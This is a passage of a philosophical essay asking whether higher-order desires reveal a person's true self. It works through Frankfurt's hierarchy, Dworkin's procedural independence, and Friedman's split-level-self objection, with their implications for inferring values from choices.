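# Do higher-order preferences reveal a person's true self, and what follows for inferring human values from behaviour?

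## Desires about desires, and what a true self might be

Higher-order preferences are desires about one's own desires. Suppose a woman who has smoked for twenty years wants a cigarette after dinner, but also wants to quit and wishes the craving would go away. If a friend asks what she really wants, she could honestly answer either "a cigarette" or "to be rid of cigarettes". Since the 1970s, philosophers have written a good deal about which of these desires is more truly hers. They often frame this as a question about her true self, meaning whatever part of her psychology represents her when her desires conflict.

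An influential answer is that the wish to be rid of the craving is more truly her own, because she formed that wish by stepping back from her desires and choosing among them. In an older version of this idea, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Plato pictured the reasoning part of the soul as a human being who ought to rule over a lion and a many-headed beast. Aristotle thought the reasoning part was most truly the person's own. The modern version ranks some desires above others, rather than reason above appetite. It has many critics, including the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who objected in 1986 that a person's principles may be the product of conditioning while the impulses that resist them are more truly her own. Anyone who tries to infer what people value from what they do and say takes some position on this dispute, knowingly or not, including people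 who build AI systems meant to act on human preferences.

### Frankfurt's hierarchy

The standard source for the modern view is the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will, rather than in their ability to reason, which is the usual answer. Many animals want things, and some seem to deliberate, but only human beings seem able to want to have different desires.

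Frankfurt started from how little the statement "A wants to X" conveys. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a teaching text from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, lists what the statement leaves open. A may feel nothing at the prospect of doing X, be unaware of wanting to, or sincerely believe that he does not want to. He may also want to refrain from X, or even prefer death to it. It takes little to have a desire in this thin sense, and a person has a great many of them, so Frankfurt needed more precise terms.

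A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as to smoke or to leave the dishes unwashed. Later writers also count desires to have things, or for the world to be a certain way. Most first-order desires never lead to action. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act. When a smoker lights up, the desire to smoke is her will, whatever she thinks of it.

A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. The simplest kind is a second-order desire, which is a desire to have or not to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt called one type of second-order desire a second-order volition: wanting a particular first-order desire to be one's will, meaning the desire that moves one to act. *Frankfurt's compatibilist theory of free will* (Speaks, 2009) illustrates these distinctions with food. Wanting to eat a bag of potato chips is a first-order desire. Wanting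 to desire celery instead is a second-order desire. It becomes a second-order volition only if I also want the desire for celery to be the one that moves me to act.

Frankfurt illustrates the distinction with a doctor who treats drug addicts. To understand his patients better, the doctor wants to feel their craving for the drug, but he does not want the craving to move him to take any. He therefore has a second-order desire to want the drug, without the matching volition. An observer who learned of this desire and offered him some of the drug would have misunderstood him.

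Frankfurt then described three people with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates it. He has a desire to take the drug and a desire to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. The desire for the drug always wins, and he can say with some justice that what drives him to take it is "a force other than his own". The wanton addict feels the same craving, and may also feel some desire to refrain, but he has no preference about which prevails. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's word for any creature without second-order volitions, including animals, small children and some adults. According to Pomona College course notes on the paper, a wanton can be perfectly rational but has no concern about what his will is. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would do what he could to bring it back.

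Unlike the wanton, the unwilling and willing addicts each identify with a desire, which means they take it as their own rather than experiencing it as alien. This idea leads easily to the hierarchical view, on which a desire is a person's own when her higher-order desires endorse it. By this standard, the smoker's desire to quit is her own, while her craving is something that happens to her.

Frankfurt did not require a second-order volition to rest on a judgement about what is good or worth doing, or to have any particular origin. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, collects the passages in which Frankfurt allowed that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming one, and may identify with a desire for no reason at all. So a person who wants her craving to determine what she does, whether on a whim or because somebody talked her into it, has identified with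 the craving as fully as a person who thought about it for a year. Such a volition is a weak basis for any claim about her values. Frankfurt's later papers add conditions, partly to answer the worry that each endorsing desire seems to need a further desire to endorse it.

### Dworkin's condition on how the endorsement came about

Gerald Dworkin, working on personal autonomy in the same years, did care where the endorsement came from. Autonomy here means self-government, living by motives that are one's own. In Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him, through a process that meets certain constraints. Christman's survey of the field, *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), quotes what Dworkin called his full formula, in which a person is autonomous if he identifies with his desires, goals and values, and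 if nothing has influenced that identification in a way that makes the process "alien to the individual". Dworkin called the second condition procedural independence. It requires that a person's reflection be free of influences that subvert her critical faculties, but permits influences that improve them.

Suppose a hypnotist makes a non-smoker crave cigarettes and approve of the craving. By the 1971 definitions, she is a willing smoker and the craving is her own, but Dworkin's formula implies that it isn't hers, because the hypnotist caused her approval. Christman adds that it would be odd to complain that someone is restraining her, since nothing prevents her from getting what she wants and the problem is how she came to want it.

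The condition is procedural because it concerns how she reached her endorsement and doesn't limit what she may endorse. A woman can satisfy it if she thinks hard, under no pressure, and joins an order that will tell her when to eat and sleep. Some philosophers find this too permissive and argue that nobody who lives under another's command is autonomous, however they came to be there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), the drawback of this stricter position is that it reserves autonomy for the ways of life a particular theorist finds acceptable.

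Dworkin's formula distinguishes subverting a person's reflection from improving it, but gives little help in deciding which influences do which. Hypnosis is easy to classify, but upbringing is much harder because everyone's ability to reflect comes from an upbringing of some kind. Christman takes two cases from the social theorist Jon Elster. In "sour grapes", a person stops wanting something because she cannot get it. In deliberate character planning, she sees that her options are limited and decides to shape her wants to fit them. Elster thought only character planning was compatible with autonomy. Yet both processes may lead to the same desires and the same contentment, in which case an observer who looked only at a person's present attitudes could not tell which process had produced them.

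In 1988 Dworkin dropped his requirement that an autonomous person identify with her motives. He now asked only that she be able to question whether she does, and to revise her desires in light of the answer. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, reconstructs his reasons. A brainwasher wrongs his victim more by interfering with her ability to accept or reject her motives than by interfering with any particular acceptance. People also go back and forth about a single desire, whereas autonomy is supposed to be a feature of a whole life or a long stretch of one. Vice objects that a person might be able to question and revise her desires but never do so, in which case she has no real control over how her life goes. The objection seems right, and it also matters for inferring values, because a person who has never exercised this capacity has no endorsements for anyone to consult.

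### Three questions inside one phrase

Dworkin called a person's higher-order preferences her "true self", and the phrase has stuck, though it is a poor one. Christman later argued, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, that people have too many conceptions of themselves, each relevant in a different setting, for any one to count as the authentic core. A person's body may be what matters most about her in a hospital, but elsewhere it may be her religion or ethnic group. Even if we consider only conflicts of desire, "true self" conflates three questions: which desires a person is responsible for, which desires should govern her for her to be autonomous, and which desires are the best evidence of what she values or of what is good for her.

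Frankfurt's own paper separated moral responsibility from freedom of the will. He thought the willing addict's will was not free, because the craving would have moved him whether he liked it or not. He also thought that this addict takes the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for taking it. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, resolves the apparent contradiction by distinguishing two ideas that Frankfurt did not separate well. The first is having the will you want when you could have had a different one, and the second is simply having the will you want. Frankfurt used "freedom of the will" only for the first, more demanding idea and treated the second as enough for responsibility.

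People are also responsible for desires that they do not endorse at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many traits are authentically mine, and fully my responsibility, even though I do not approve of them. Chen gives the examples of laziness and envy, which we admit are ours while we struggle to overcome them. A man who belittles a colleague out of envy does not escape blame by showing that he disapproves of envy. A theory of the true self built to settle questions of blame would therefore have to count his envy as part of his true self, even though his higher-order desires reject it.

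Endorsement applies most naturally to questions of autonomy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt and Dworkin were trying to say what kind of individual freedom deserves protection. We have strong reason not to interfere with a decision that fits a person's self-consciously held values, even when we would have decided otherwise. We may have less reason to leave alone a weak-willed decision, made against the person's better judgement and her conscious wish to do something else. This explains why it can be respectful to hide a friend's cigarettes if she has asked you to, but presumptuous if she has thought about it and likes smoking. But this is an account of who should decide, and smoking is still bad for the contented smoker even if she has every right to be left alone.

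The word "identify" causes part of the confusion. Critics of the hierarchical view have long complained that identifying with a desire can mean either admitting that it is part of oneself or approving of it. An addict can admit that an addiction he loathes is part of him, so identification in that sense does not show that he is autonomous. If identifying means approving, nobody fully identifies with herself unless she is, in Christman's phrase, perfect in her own eyes. The complaint is fair, but each sense suits a different question. We look roughly for admission when we hold people responsible, and for something closer to approval when we ask whose decision to respect.

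Neither sense was designed for the question about evidence, which matters most to anybody trying to infer values. A reaction can be good evidence of what a person values even if it has no authority. A doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen and sees him wince learns something about where it hurts, whether or not he endorses wincing. Similarly, a flash of resentment may indicate something a person cares about even if she would be ashamed to act on it. Her considered endorsement may also mislead if she formed it on a whim or under years of pressure. Procedural independence therefore has a second use, as a test of reliability. We might trust an endorsement less if it was produced by pressure, just as we trust a witness less when we learn that someone coached her.

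What a person values can differ from what is good for her. A dancer may knowingly value dancing above her health, but her health is still part of her good. Whether an observer should seek what she values or what is good for her is a moral question that no theory of the structure of desire settles.

The willing addict shows that responsibility, autonomy, values and welfare can be separate questions. Frankfurt would say that he may be responsible for taking the drug. For Dworkin, whether he is autonomous depends on how he came to be pleased with his addiction. His pleasure is some evidence that he values the drug, but rather poor evidence that it is good for him. If we were told only that the craving belongs to his true self, we would learn very little about any of these questions.

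### Choices as evidence

A revealed preference is one that economists infer from a person's choices. If she takes tea when she could have had coffee on the same terms, they infer that she prefers tea. This method doesn't require a theory of her self or inner life, or trust in what she says about herself, but it does require her choices to be consistent. If she takes coffee the next time, with nothing else changed, no single ranking fits both choices.

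Conflicting desires make it hard to infer a person's values from her choices. A smoker might buy a packet on Monday, throw half of it away on Tuesday and buy nicotine patches on Wednesday. An economist can make these choices consistent by treating the occasions as different, so that she prefers smoking in the evening and not smoking in the morning, but this doesn't establish which choice shows what she values. Consistent choices can be ambiguous too, since Frankfurt's three addicts might all buy the same drug every day at the same price. In his terms, a purchase is evidence of which desire was the buyer's will, but it doesn't show whether he wanted that desire to win, as the willing addict does and the unwilling addict does not.

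## Friedman's case: a trained principle and an impulse that resists it

In *Autonomy and the split-level self*, Marilyn Friedman (1986) argued that conditioning may have produced a person's desires about her desires, and that her resistance to them may be closer to what she is really like. The hierarchical view treats these desires as an upper level of the self, with authority over the level below. On that view, an observer who looked past her behaviour and learned which of her desires she wants to win would know which desire is her own, but if Friedman is right, he might have it backwards.

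Christman illustrates the objection with a woman who hates doing the dishes. Her upbringing has conditioned her to accept an oppressive standard of how a wife should behave, and she makes herself wash up out of duty to that role. Her hatred of the job has survived the conditioning, and it may seem to tell us more about who she is than her sense of duty does.

A principle like "a wife keeps a clean kitchen" is about kitchens rather than desires, so it isn't strictly a higher-order desire. The case bears on Frankfurt's theory only if the woman also wants her reluctance not to move her. That seems a fair reading of someone who forces herself to do the washing-up, and Frankfurt would call this want a second-order volition.

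Her desires then have almost the same structure as those of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Each has a desire, his for the drug and hers to leave the dishes, and wants not to act on it. He acts on his and she doesn't, but by Frankfurt's standard this only makes her freer, since she has the will she wants. Yet it is natural to think of the addict's craving as alien to him, and much less natural to think of the woman's hatred that way. If both reactions are right, something besides the structure of a person's desires must help determine which of them are her own.

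### What the argument refutes

In steps, the argument is:

1. On the hierarchical view, when a person's higher-order desire conflicts with a first-order desire, the higher-order desire represents her, simply because it is higher-order.
2. An upbringing can condition a woman to hold a principle that fits an oppressive standard, and to want that principle to prevail over her contrary impulses.
3. She may still have a first-order impulse that resists the principle.
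4. In that conflict, the conditioned principle does not represent her.
5. So a desire can be higher-order without representing the person who has it, and the hierarchical view, as stated in step 1, is false.

Christman says only that Frankfurt's and Dworkin's conditions seem to imply the claim in step 1. Steps 2 and 3 are hard to deny, since they require only that such a woman could exist. Most of the dispute is about step 4. Friedman's case for it is partly an appeal to intuition and partly a challenge to her opponents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that it begs the question to assume an uncaused "true self" at the top of the hierarchy. Desires about desires have causes too, and "higher" means only that one desire is about another. For example, a teenager who thinks craving cigarettes is grown-up may wish she craved them, which is a higher-order desire.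 If she also dislikes the taste of smoke, nobody would trust the wish over the dislike just because the wish is higher-order.

The conclusion is only that a desire can be higher-order without representing the person who has it. Higher-order desires might still represent people most of the time, and endorsement might still be necessary for a desire to be someone's own. The argument doesn't imply that the woman ought to leave the dishes in the sink, and it gives no general reason to prefer impulses to principles. Many people reached their principles by thinking hard, and have their worst impulses when they are tired or drunk.

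Christman reports that Friedman herself drew a stronger conclusion, that the woman's higher-order preferences reflect her true self much less than her resisting impulses do. This requires a further premise about the impulse, because discrediting the principle does not by itself show that the impulse represents her, and perhaps neither does. The replies to Friedman look rather different depending on whether we test them against the limited conclusion or the stronger one.

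### Can the hierarchical view accommodate her?

Dworkin's 1981 formula allows for the limited conclusion that the woman's principle isn't her own. It requires procedural independence, meaning that nothing has subverted the person's reflection, and the woman's conditioning presumably did subvert hers. But the formula also counts a desire as hers only if she identifies with it, and she doesn't identify with her hatred of the dishes. She would then have no desire of her own on the subject, although she has felt strongly about it every evening for years. So Friedman's case is still a problem for Dworkin, though a smaller one than for Frankfurt's 1971 theory, which placed no condition on where a second-order volition came from.

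Christman answered Friedman the following year in the same journal with *Autonomy: A Defense of the Split-Level Self* (1987), which defends Dworkin's account. Droege's *Life as an Adjunct* (2008) cites it in suggesting that higher-order theories may not be committed to the strict ranking that Friedman attacked. Christman's survey, published a year after his reply, describes the sort of repair he had in mind. A theorist could add a condition on the act of identification, beyond higher-order approval, that captures the idea of self-government without giving special metaphysical status to any of the "selves" involved when a person evaluates herself. Higher-order desires would then matter because forming them is part of how a person governs her life, and the theorist would not need to call them her true self.

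This is a reasonable defence of a hierarchical theory, but it implies the limited conclusion that approval alone is not enough, because approval counts only if a further condition is met. Christman seems to accept this. He wrote that a person "certainly" cannot be autonomous in a desire if manipulation produced her endorsement of it, and that it was still an open question whether anyone could state the missing condition satisfactorily. The proposed conditions, including ones on a desire's history and on a person's competence to reflect, are discussed in a separate literature.

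Another way to defend the hierarchical view is to add a level. Perhaps the woman wishes she cared less about being a good wife. That would be a third-order desire, about her second-order volition, and it would favour the impulse. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) presents the hierarchical view as already allowing for this, since a higher-order endorsement counts only if the person has no aversion to it at some still higher level. If the woman has such an aversion, the hierarchical view gives the same verdict on her principle as Friedman does.

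But we can suppose that she has no third-order desire. She hates the dishes, wants her hatred not to move her, and has never wished to be the kind of person who wants otherwise. The original intuition about her seems no weaker, so a third-order desire can't have been its source. Higher-order desires can also come from indoctrination, which is why Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that moving to a higher level can never guarantee that a choice expresses someone's autonomy. A thorough upbringing would teach a girl to keep house, to want to want this, and to be ashamed of any doubts about it. And if a woman does come to wish that she cared less about her role, a likely explanation is that she hates what the role involves, in which case the wish itself comes from the impulse.

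### Is the impulse any better?

The woman's hatred of washing-up is unlikely to be innate. She may have acquired it by watching her brothers go out to play while she dried the plates, or by growing up in a house where servants did the work. If conditioning is enough to show that a desire doesn't represent her, then neither the hatred nor the principle represents her. Friedman can't dismiss this objection, because she criticises the idea of an uncaused true self at the top of the hierarchy and so can't consistently assume one at the bottom.

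Some philosophers deny that ordinary social conditioning threatens autonomy. Copp, in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, observes that we might not have any values without a society, a family and friends to shape them. A child does not choose her values autonomously, but on Copp's view this does not undermine her autonomy, because socialisation makes her capable of it. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000), a defence of hierarchical theories, credits David Zimmerman with the related thought that if human beings are part of nature, any autonomy they have must have developed out of something that was not autonomous.

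If this is right, the woman's principle could still be her own even though she got it from her upbringing. Step 4 has to rest on something more specific about the upbringing. Perhaps it punished her for asking questions, or trained her for other people's convenience. Her hatred of the dishes has survived years of pressure to give it up. That is some reason to think it has a source independent of the training, much as we give more weight to a witness who keeps to her story under pressure. But it suggests only independence from that one influence, since nicotine cravings and prejudices also survive years of pressure.

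We may also side with the woman's impulse only because we dislike her principle, since the description of the case includes the word "oppressive". To test this, we can change the principle and keep everything else the same. Suppose a boy grows up in a strict pacifist household, where his parents shame him for every show of temper. As a man he believes that violence is wrong and wants his anger never to move him, but he still feels the urge to hit anyone who insults him. His conditioning was as heavy as the woman's and his impulse is as persistent, but few people would say that the urge is his true self. In experiments, too, moral approval seems to affect people's judgements about true selves.

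Isaiah Berlin saw a political danger in this habit. In a passage that Christman quotes, he warned that a person who claims to know what others' real selves want can "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies" and bully them on behalf of those selves. In Friedman's case, a husband and a well-meaning visitor could both pose this danger by crediting the wife with the self they prefer. The husband may insist that deep down she is devoted to the home, and the visitor may insist that deep down she is a rebel.

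The suspicion seriously weakens the stronger conclusion, that the impulse represents the woman better than the principle does, because the same claim about the pacifist is so implausible. The limited conclusion still holds. If we think the pacifist's principle is his own, we think so because he has since thought it through, or because non-violence is worth caring about. The mere fact that he also has a desire about his desires has little to do with it.

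*Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* helps explain why the stronger conclusion is still tempting. It describes two conflicting intuitions about being true to ourselves. The "Platonic" intuition is that it involves lucid reflection and that the unexamined life is inferior. The "Nietzschean" intuition is that it involves unreflective immediacy and that examining one's life is corrosive. Most people are probably drawn to both. The case of the woman who hates the dishes appeals to the Nietzschean intuition, and the pacifist's case appeals to the Platonic one.

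### Letting impulses check principles

Droege recounts Friedman's view using the example of a woman who values "above all else, care for home and family". The burden and insecurity of being a homemaker make her persistently unhappy, and Friedman treats this unhappiness as a signal to revise the value. If the woman stops putting home and family above all else because she wants relief, she acts autonomously, even though she denies a higher-order value to satisfy a first-order desire. Friedman did not propose, however, that first-order desires should generally outrank higher-order values. By Frankfurt's 1971 definitions, the woman's desire for relief would have prevailed over the desire she wanted to act on, at least until she formed a new volition that approved of the change.

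On Friedman's account, a person assesses her first-order desires in the light of her higher-order values, and also checks those values against her first-order desires. For example, the homemaker might want to go to bed one evening without cooking. Her commitment to her family gives her a reason to cook anyway, and the next morning she may be glad she did. But if she wants to be out of the kitchen every evening for five years and is never glad afterwards that she cooked, she has a reason to doubt the commitment. Friedman called this process integration, and thought it should include everyday motives, intermediate standards and the highest principles. She kept the distinction between levels and gave up only the rule that the higher ones always have authority over the lower.

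*It's Easy Being Free* suggests that a person whose will conflicts with her second-order volitions can change either, and that changing the second-order volitions could sometimes be the most rational option because they are arguably more responsive to reasons. The homemaker can reconsider whether her family has to come before everything else, and change her mind, more easily than she can argue herself out of being exhausted.

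Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a problem for this account. His craving lasts for years and resisting it makes him miserable, so on a crude reading of Friedman he ought to reconsider his objection to drugs. Friedman could answer that dissatisfaction is a reason to review a principle but doesn't show that the principle is wrong. When the addict reviews his, he may conclude that his craving has a chemical explanation and that he was right to object. When the homemaker reviews hers, she finds that her unhappiness is about overwork and insecurity, which do bear on whether her principle is a good one to live by.

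But a person ordinarily carries out such a review by reflecting, which seems to return the final say to the higher level. If Friedman insists that neither level has the final say, it is unclear how to settle the matter when a principle and an impulse count against each other. She might answer that the right outcome is whichever leaves the person integrated. But the homemaker could become integrated either by giving up her principle or by learning to like her life as it is, and integration alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

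### When nothing resists

In a contented case, conditioning is so thorough that a person's desires agree at every level. Christman describes a woman whose upbringing has taught her to see the life of a subservient housewife as her true calling. She approves of her first-order desires and identifies with them, so she passes the hierarchical test. Christman thinks it obvious that she has been manipulated and that her values are not really her own.

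The contented woman's case and Friedman's both involve a housewife and a conditioned role, but they raise different problems. Friedman's woman, who hates the dishes, gives us a reason to doubt that her higher-order desires should have authority over her impulses. The contented woman's desires don't conflict, so if something is wrong with them, a critic has to appeal to how she acquired them or to what she desires.

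The best-known contented case is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses at length. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and moves to a new city for his job. The philosopher Andrea Westlund finds her remarkably unambivalent, and notes that she seems to be autonomous on Frankfurt's account. Susan Babbitt holds that habitual servility defines the wife's sense of self, and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to such a self. But Hill mentions that the wife has friendships of her own and preferences about where to live, which she counts as insignificant. A patient observer might find some resistance there, and complete agreement at every level may be rarer in life than in philosophers' examples.

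Still, the contented case is a serious objection to Friedman's positive account. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, argues that a person can have a coherent, integrated set of desires that results entirely from manipulative conditioning. Requiring coherence over her whole life doesn't help, because someone brainwashed severely enough would go on developing along the lines her brainwashers laid down. This seems to refute the idea that integration is sufficient for autonomy. It is a weaker objection to Friedman's advice about dissatisfaction, which could only help people who feel dissatisfied.

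Diana Meyers, whose theory of autonomy has much in common with Friedman's, made a similar concession in writing about female genital cutting. She accepted that a "well-integrated and smoothly functioning self" might still need a drastic overhaul. She favoured education programmes that invite women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, or to imagine the lives of women who share their religion but not their culture. If a woman leaves such a programme with doubts she did not have before, it may be hard to tell whether the programme uncovered her resistance or produced it.

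### Friedman's later account

By the time Friedman returned to the subject in *Autonomy, Gender, and Politics* (2003), feminist philosophers had attacked the ideal of autonomy on several grounds. One, as Mackenzie recounts in a review of the book, was that the ideal assumes a metaphysically dubious true self. Friedman kept the ideal and defined autonomy as acting on wants that one has endorsed in self-reflection.

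This sounds like the view Friedman attacked in 1986, but she understood reflection broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she held that reflection need not be conscious or highly deliberate, and that emotions, desires and imagination can be ways of attending to what one cares about. So the woman's hatred of the dishes can be part of how she assesses her role, not just something she assesses by her principles. Charles (2006) doubted that philosophers could rework autonomy to make it useful to feminists. She thought that assumptions such as the link between self-government and self-regulation are part of the concept, so a theory without them would be about something other than autonomy.

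In Friedman's account, reflection may end in wholehearted endorsement, wholehearted repudiation or a half-hearted commitment. The values a person endorses must also be "deep" and "pervasive". Droege explains that a deep value is one a person holds consistently, chooses over others and uses to justify further choices, while a pervasive value is relevant in many situations. These requirements do not restrict the content of the values.

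Friedman applied the account to a woman who stays with an abusive partner because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Coercion makes her reflections a less reliable guide to what she really cares about, but Friedman thought they might still be accurate. If those beliefs are what she really cares about, her preference to stay is autonomous. She may even know that staying will reduce her future autonomy, but value other things more.

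Friedman was reluctant to call such a woman fully autonomous, so she proposed a threshold. The woman's choice is above it, but she is less autonomous than someone who repudiates "autonomy-devaluing norms" altogether. The compromise is understandable but fits awkwardly with the rest of the theory. If the content of a person's values makes no difference to whether she is autonomous, it is odd that accepting a particular kind of norm should make her less so.

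Droege reports that Friedman does not consider ambivalent action autonomous, because it does not come from a coherent self. If the woman who hates the dishes is still ambivalent after reflecting, then she isn't autonomous when she washes them. A contented housewife who wholeheartedly endorses her role can be autonomous. Oddly, then, a woman whose conditioning was incomplete may count as less autonomous than one whose conditioning worked perfectly.

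Friedman has a partial defence. She also argued that a liberal culture should tolerate practices that violate women's rights only if the women choose them under suitable conditions, including real alternatives, freedom from manipulation and an upbringing that develops their ability to choose. Many contented housewives would have lacked these. A woman's hatred of the dishes can also be good evidence of what she cares about, even if her ambivalence prevents her from living by it. But this defence separates autonomy from evidence of values, so an observer who wanted only the evidence would have no reason to prefer people whose desires agree.

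### People who stay divided

Droege thinks that requiring integration is a mistake, and she uses herself as the main example. She was about to begin another year as an adjunct professor of philosophy, a marginal position without benefits, after deciding to prioritize her family. She had reflected on her values for years and found no coercion in how she came to hold them. When snow closed the school, she was happy to go sledding with her son. But when she talked to colleagues about her job, she sometimes saw pity and condescension in their faces and felt powerless. She wanted to be both a philosopher and a mother, and endorsed both values equally.

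On Friedman's account, as on Frankfurt's, Droege must resolve this conflict before she can act autonomously. She objects that most people, especially women, are ambivalent most of the time, and that the conflict doesn't make either of her values less a part of her. She borrows from the philosopher María Lugones the idea that a person may live in several "worlds", each of which constructs that person differently. Lugones found that she was playful in one world but not in another. Droege concludes that autonomy is relative to an aspect of the self. As a member of her family, she autonomously chose to be an adjunct, but as a philosopher she rejects that choice. Others have made related objections to Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness. Edwina Barvosa-Carter, for example, thinks ambivalence is often inescapable for mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions, according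 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Zillmer (2008) argues in *The Unity of Identity* that a unified identity is an ideal because conflict undermines a person's autonomy and integrity. Droege disagrees with this less than she seems to. She accepts that her own conflict limits her autonomy, and says it would be unacceptable simply to call herself autonomous in one world and not in another. Unity can be an ideal without being a requirement. Her objection does succeed against anyone who treats a lasting conflict as proof that a person has yet to work out what she values, because Droege knows that she values two things her profession makes hard to combine.

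Droege's example also complicates Friedman's advice about dissatisfaction. Friedman took the homemaker's lasting unhappiness as a reason to revise a principle. Droege's unhappiness was lasting too, but she attributed much of it to the gender wage gap, the way people raise girls, and the inflexibility of academic jobs, and she thought these were what needed to change. The homemaker might reach the same conclusion, since the insecurity of her position depends on money as well as on her values.

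Other people are unhappy because of a standard they accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Paul Benson's example of an eighteen-year-old student who has good marks and many friends but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. Her distress may be a good reason to give up the standard, but it comes from failing to meet that standard, so it is no sign that any part of her rejects it.

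## What could give a reflective desire its authority

On the hierarchical view, a smoker's craving is her own only if she endorses it. But her endorsement is also a desire, and Friedman's case suggests that an upbringing can produce such desires as readily as it produces tastes in food. Why doesn't the endorsement need an endorsement of its own? Some philosophers answer by adding a condition to the hierarchy, and others by giving up the hierarchy. Two examples of housewives are good tests of these answers. Friedman's housewife hates washing the dishes but does it out of a trained sense of duty, while the contented housewife has desires that agree at every level.

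### Where the endorsements run out

Irving Thalberg raised the question as an objection to Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence. As Christman reconstructs his argument, identifying with a desire can make the desire autonomous only if the act of identification is itself autonomous. If identification is the source of autonomy, the person must also identify with that act at a higher level, then with this further act, and so on without end. Nobody has infinitely many levels of desire, and most people would struggle to say whether they have even a third-order desire, such as wanting to want to want to quit smoking.

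If the series stops, nothing endorses the desire at the top. Christman calls this the ab initio ("from the beginning") problem. A desire that isn't a person's own can't make another desire her own.

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) had already raised a different difficulty by asking whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires, having them without caring which of them wins. A smoker might want her desire to quit to prevail because she would live longer, and also want her craving to prevail because smoking reminds her of her youth. If she doesn't care which of these second-order volitions wins, it is hard to see how either represents her. Watson argued that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires.

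Frankfurt anticipated this regress in 1971. He wrote that common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep most people from endlessly forming higher-order desires, and that once someone identifies decisively with a desire, there is no further question about whether they endorse it. Watson thought this reply arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to consider any higher-order desires.

Thalberg's and Watson's objections often appear together, but they need different answers. To answer Watson, a theorist must find an attitude that isn't just another contender among a person's desires. The ab initio problem is about where a person's attitudes come from, and it would remain even if Watson's objection were fully answered. Frankfurt's later papers deal mostly with Watson's objection.

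### Deciding, and having no wish to change

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt conceded that being higher-order does not by itself give a desire authority. According to Rostbøll, he also described division within a person's higher-order volitions. For example, a man might want both his ambition and his love of a quiet life to move him. Frankfurt thought the man could settle this conflict by committing decisively, which means committing without reservation because he believes that no accurate inquiry would change his mind.

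Frankfurt compared stopping there to checking arithmetic, to show that it isn't arbitrary. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the total as often as he likes, but once he is confident that every further check would give the same total, he has a good reason to stop. He stops because he expects the results to agree, so the comparison does answer the charge that Frankfurt simply forbade further questions.

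The comparison with checking a sum suits doubt better than conflict, however. A sum has a correct total for the checks to confirm, but someone torn between two desires has to embrace one and make the other what Frankfurt called an "outlaw". Holton (2009), in *Identification*, points out that such decisions need not be consistent. A person might choose work over exercise, exercise over seeing friends, and seeing friends over work. If each decision permanently rejects the losing desire, the one that remains depends on which pair the person considered first.

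Outlawing a desire may also be bad for a person. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, recounts an objection that David Velleman based on Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father but repressed the hatred. Velleman thinks the Rat Man fell ill from trying to dissociate himself from one of his emotions, which is roughly what Frankfurt prescribes. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas identification does not. That seems a fair reply, and the woman who hates the dishes is aware that she hates them. But she still hates them after deciding that the hatred is an outlaw, and an observer can still learn something from it.

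Frankfurt's 1987 account implies that her principle is her own if she has decided in favour of duty without reservation. If she has reservations, she hasn't identified with it decisively. The contented woman's role is her own as long as she has made a decision about it, though she may never have had occasion to. In both cases, the woman need only believe that further inquiry would not change her mind, even if she is wrong because her upbringing kept the relevant facts from her. Christman suggests that Frankfurt might have meant that the identification must be objectively reasonable. That would be a large change to the theory, since rationality would then determine much of what Frankfurt had left to the will.

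Frankfurt later gave up the emphasis on decisions, since a person can make a decision and remain dissatisfied with it. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he held instead that she must be satisfied with her endorsing desire. She is satisfied when she has no tendency to change her condition, which he described as "simply having no interest in making changes". This satisfaction isn't a further belief, feeling or intention. People who are comfortable in a room leave the thermostat alone without needing to approve of doing so. Because satisfaction is the absence of a tendency to change, it adds no further attitude that could continue the regress.

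Velleman objected that a depressed person may also have no inclination to change anything. Frankfurt had tried to exclude such cases by requiring the absence of restlessness to be reflective, that is, to come from the person's understanding and evaluation of her condition. Rostbøll doubts that she can evaluate her condition without taking a stance towards it, and we can then ask whether that stance is her own. But if she takes no stance, she resembles the wanton, who doesn't care about his will either. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* defends Frankfurt in part, arguing that his critics look for ethical foundations when he aimed to describe how people can avoid being passive about what they care about. This doesn't answer Rostbøll, who complains that satisfaction itself looks passive.

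Hating the dishes doesn't by itself make the woman ambivalent in the sense of Frankfurt's 1992 paper. As Holton explains, Frankfurt treated first-order desires as mere impulses, and a clash between impulses doesn't divide the will. If she is restless only about the washing-up and never about her principle, the principle is hers on this account. The contented woman's principle is even more clearly her own, because she isn't restless about anything. This result is uncomfortable, since thorough conditioning would be meant to produce exactly that contentment.

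### Judging that something is worth doing

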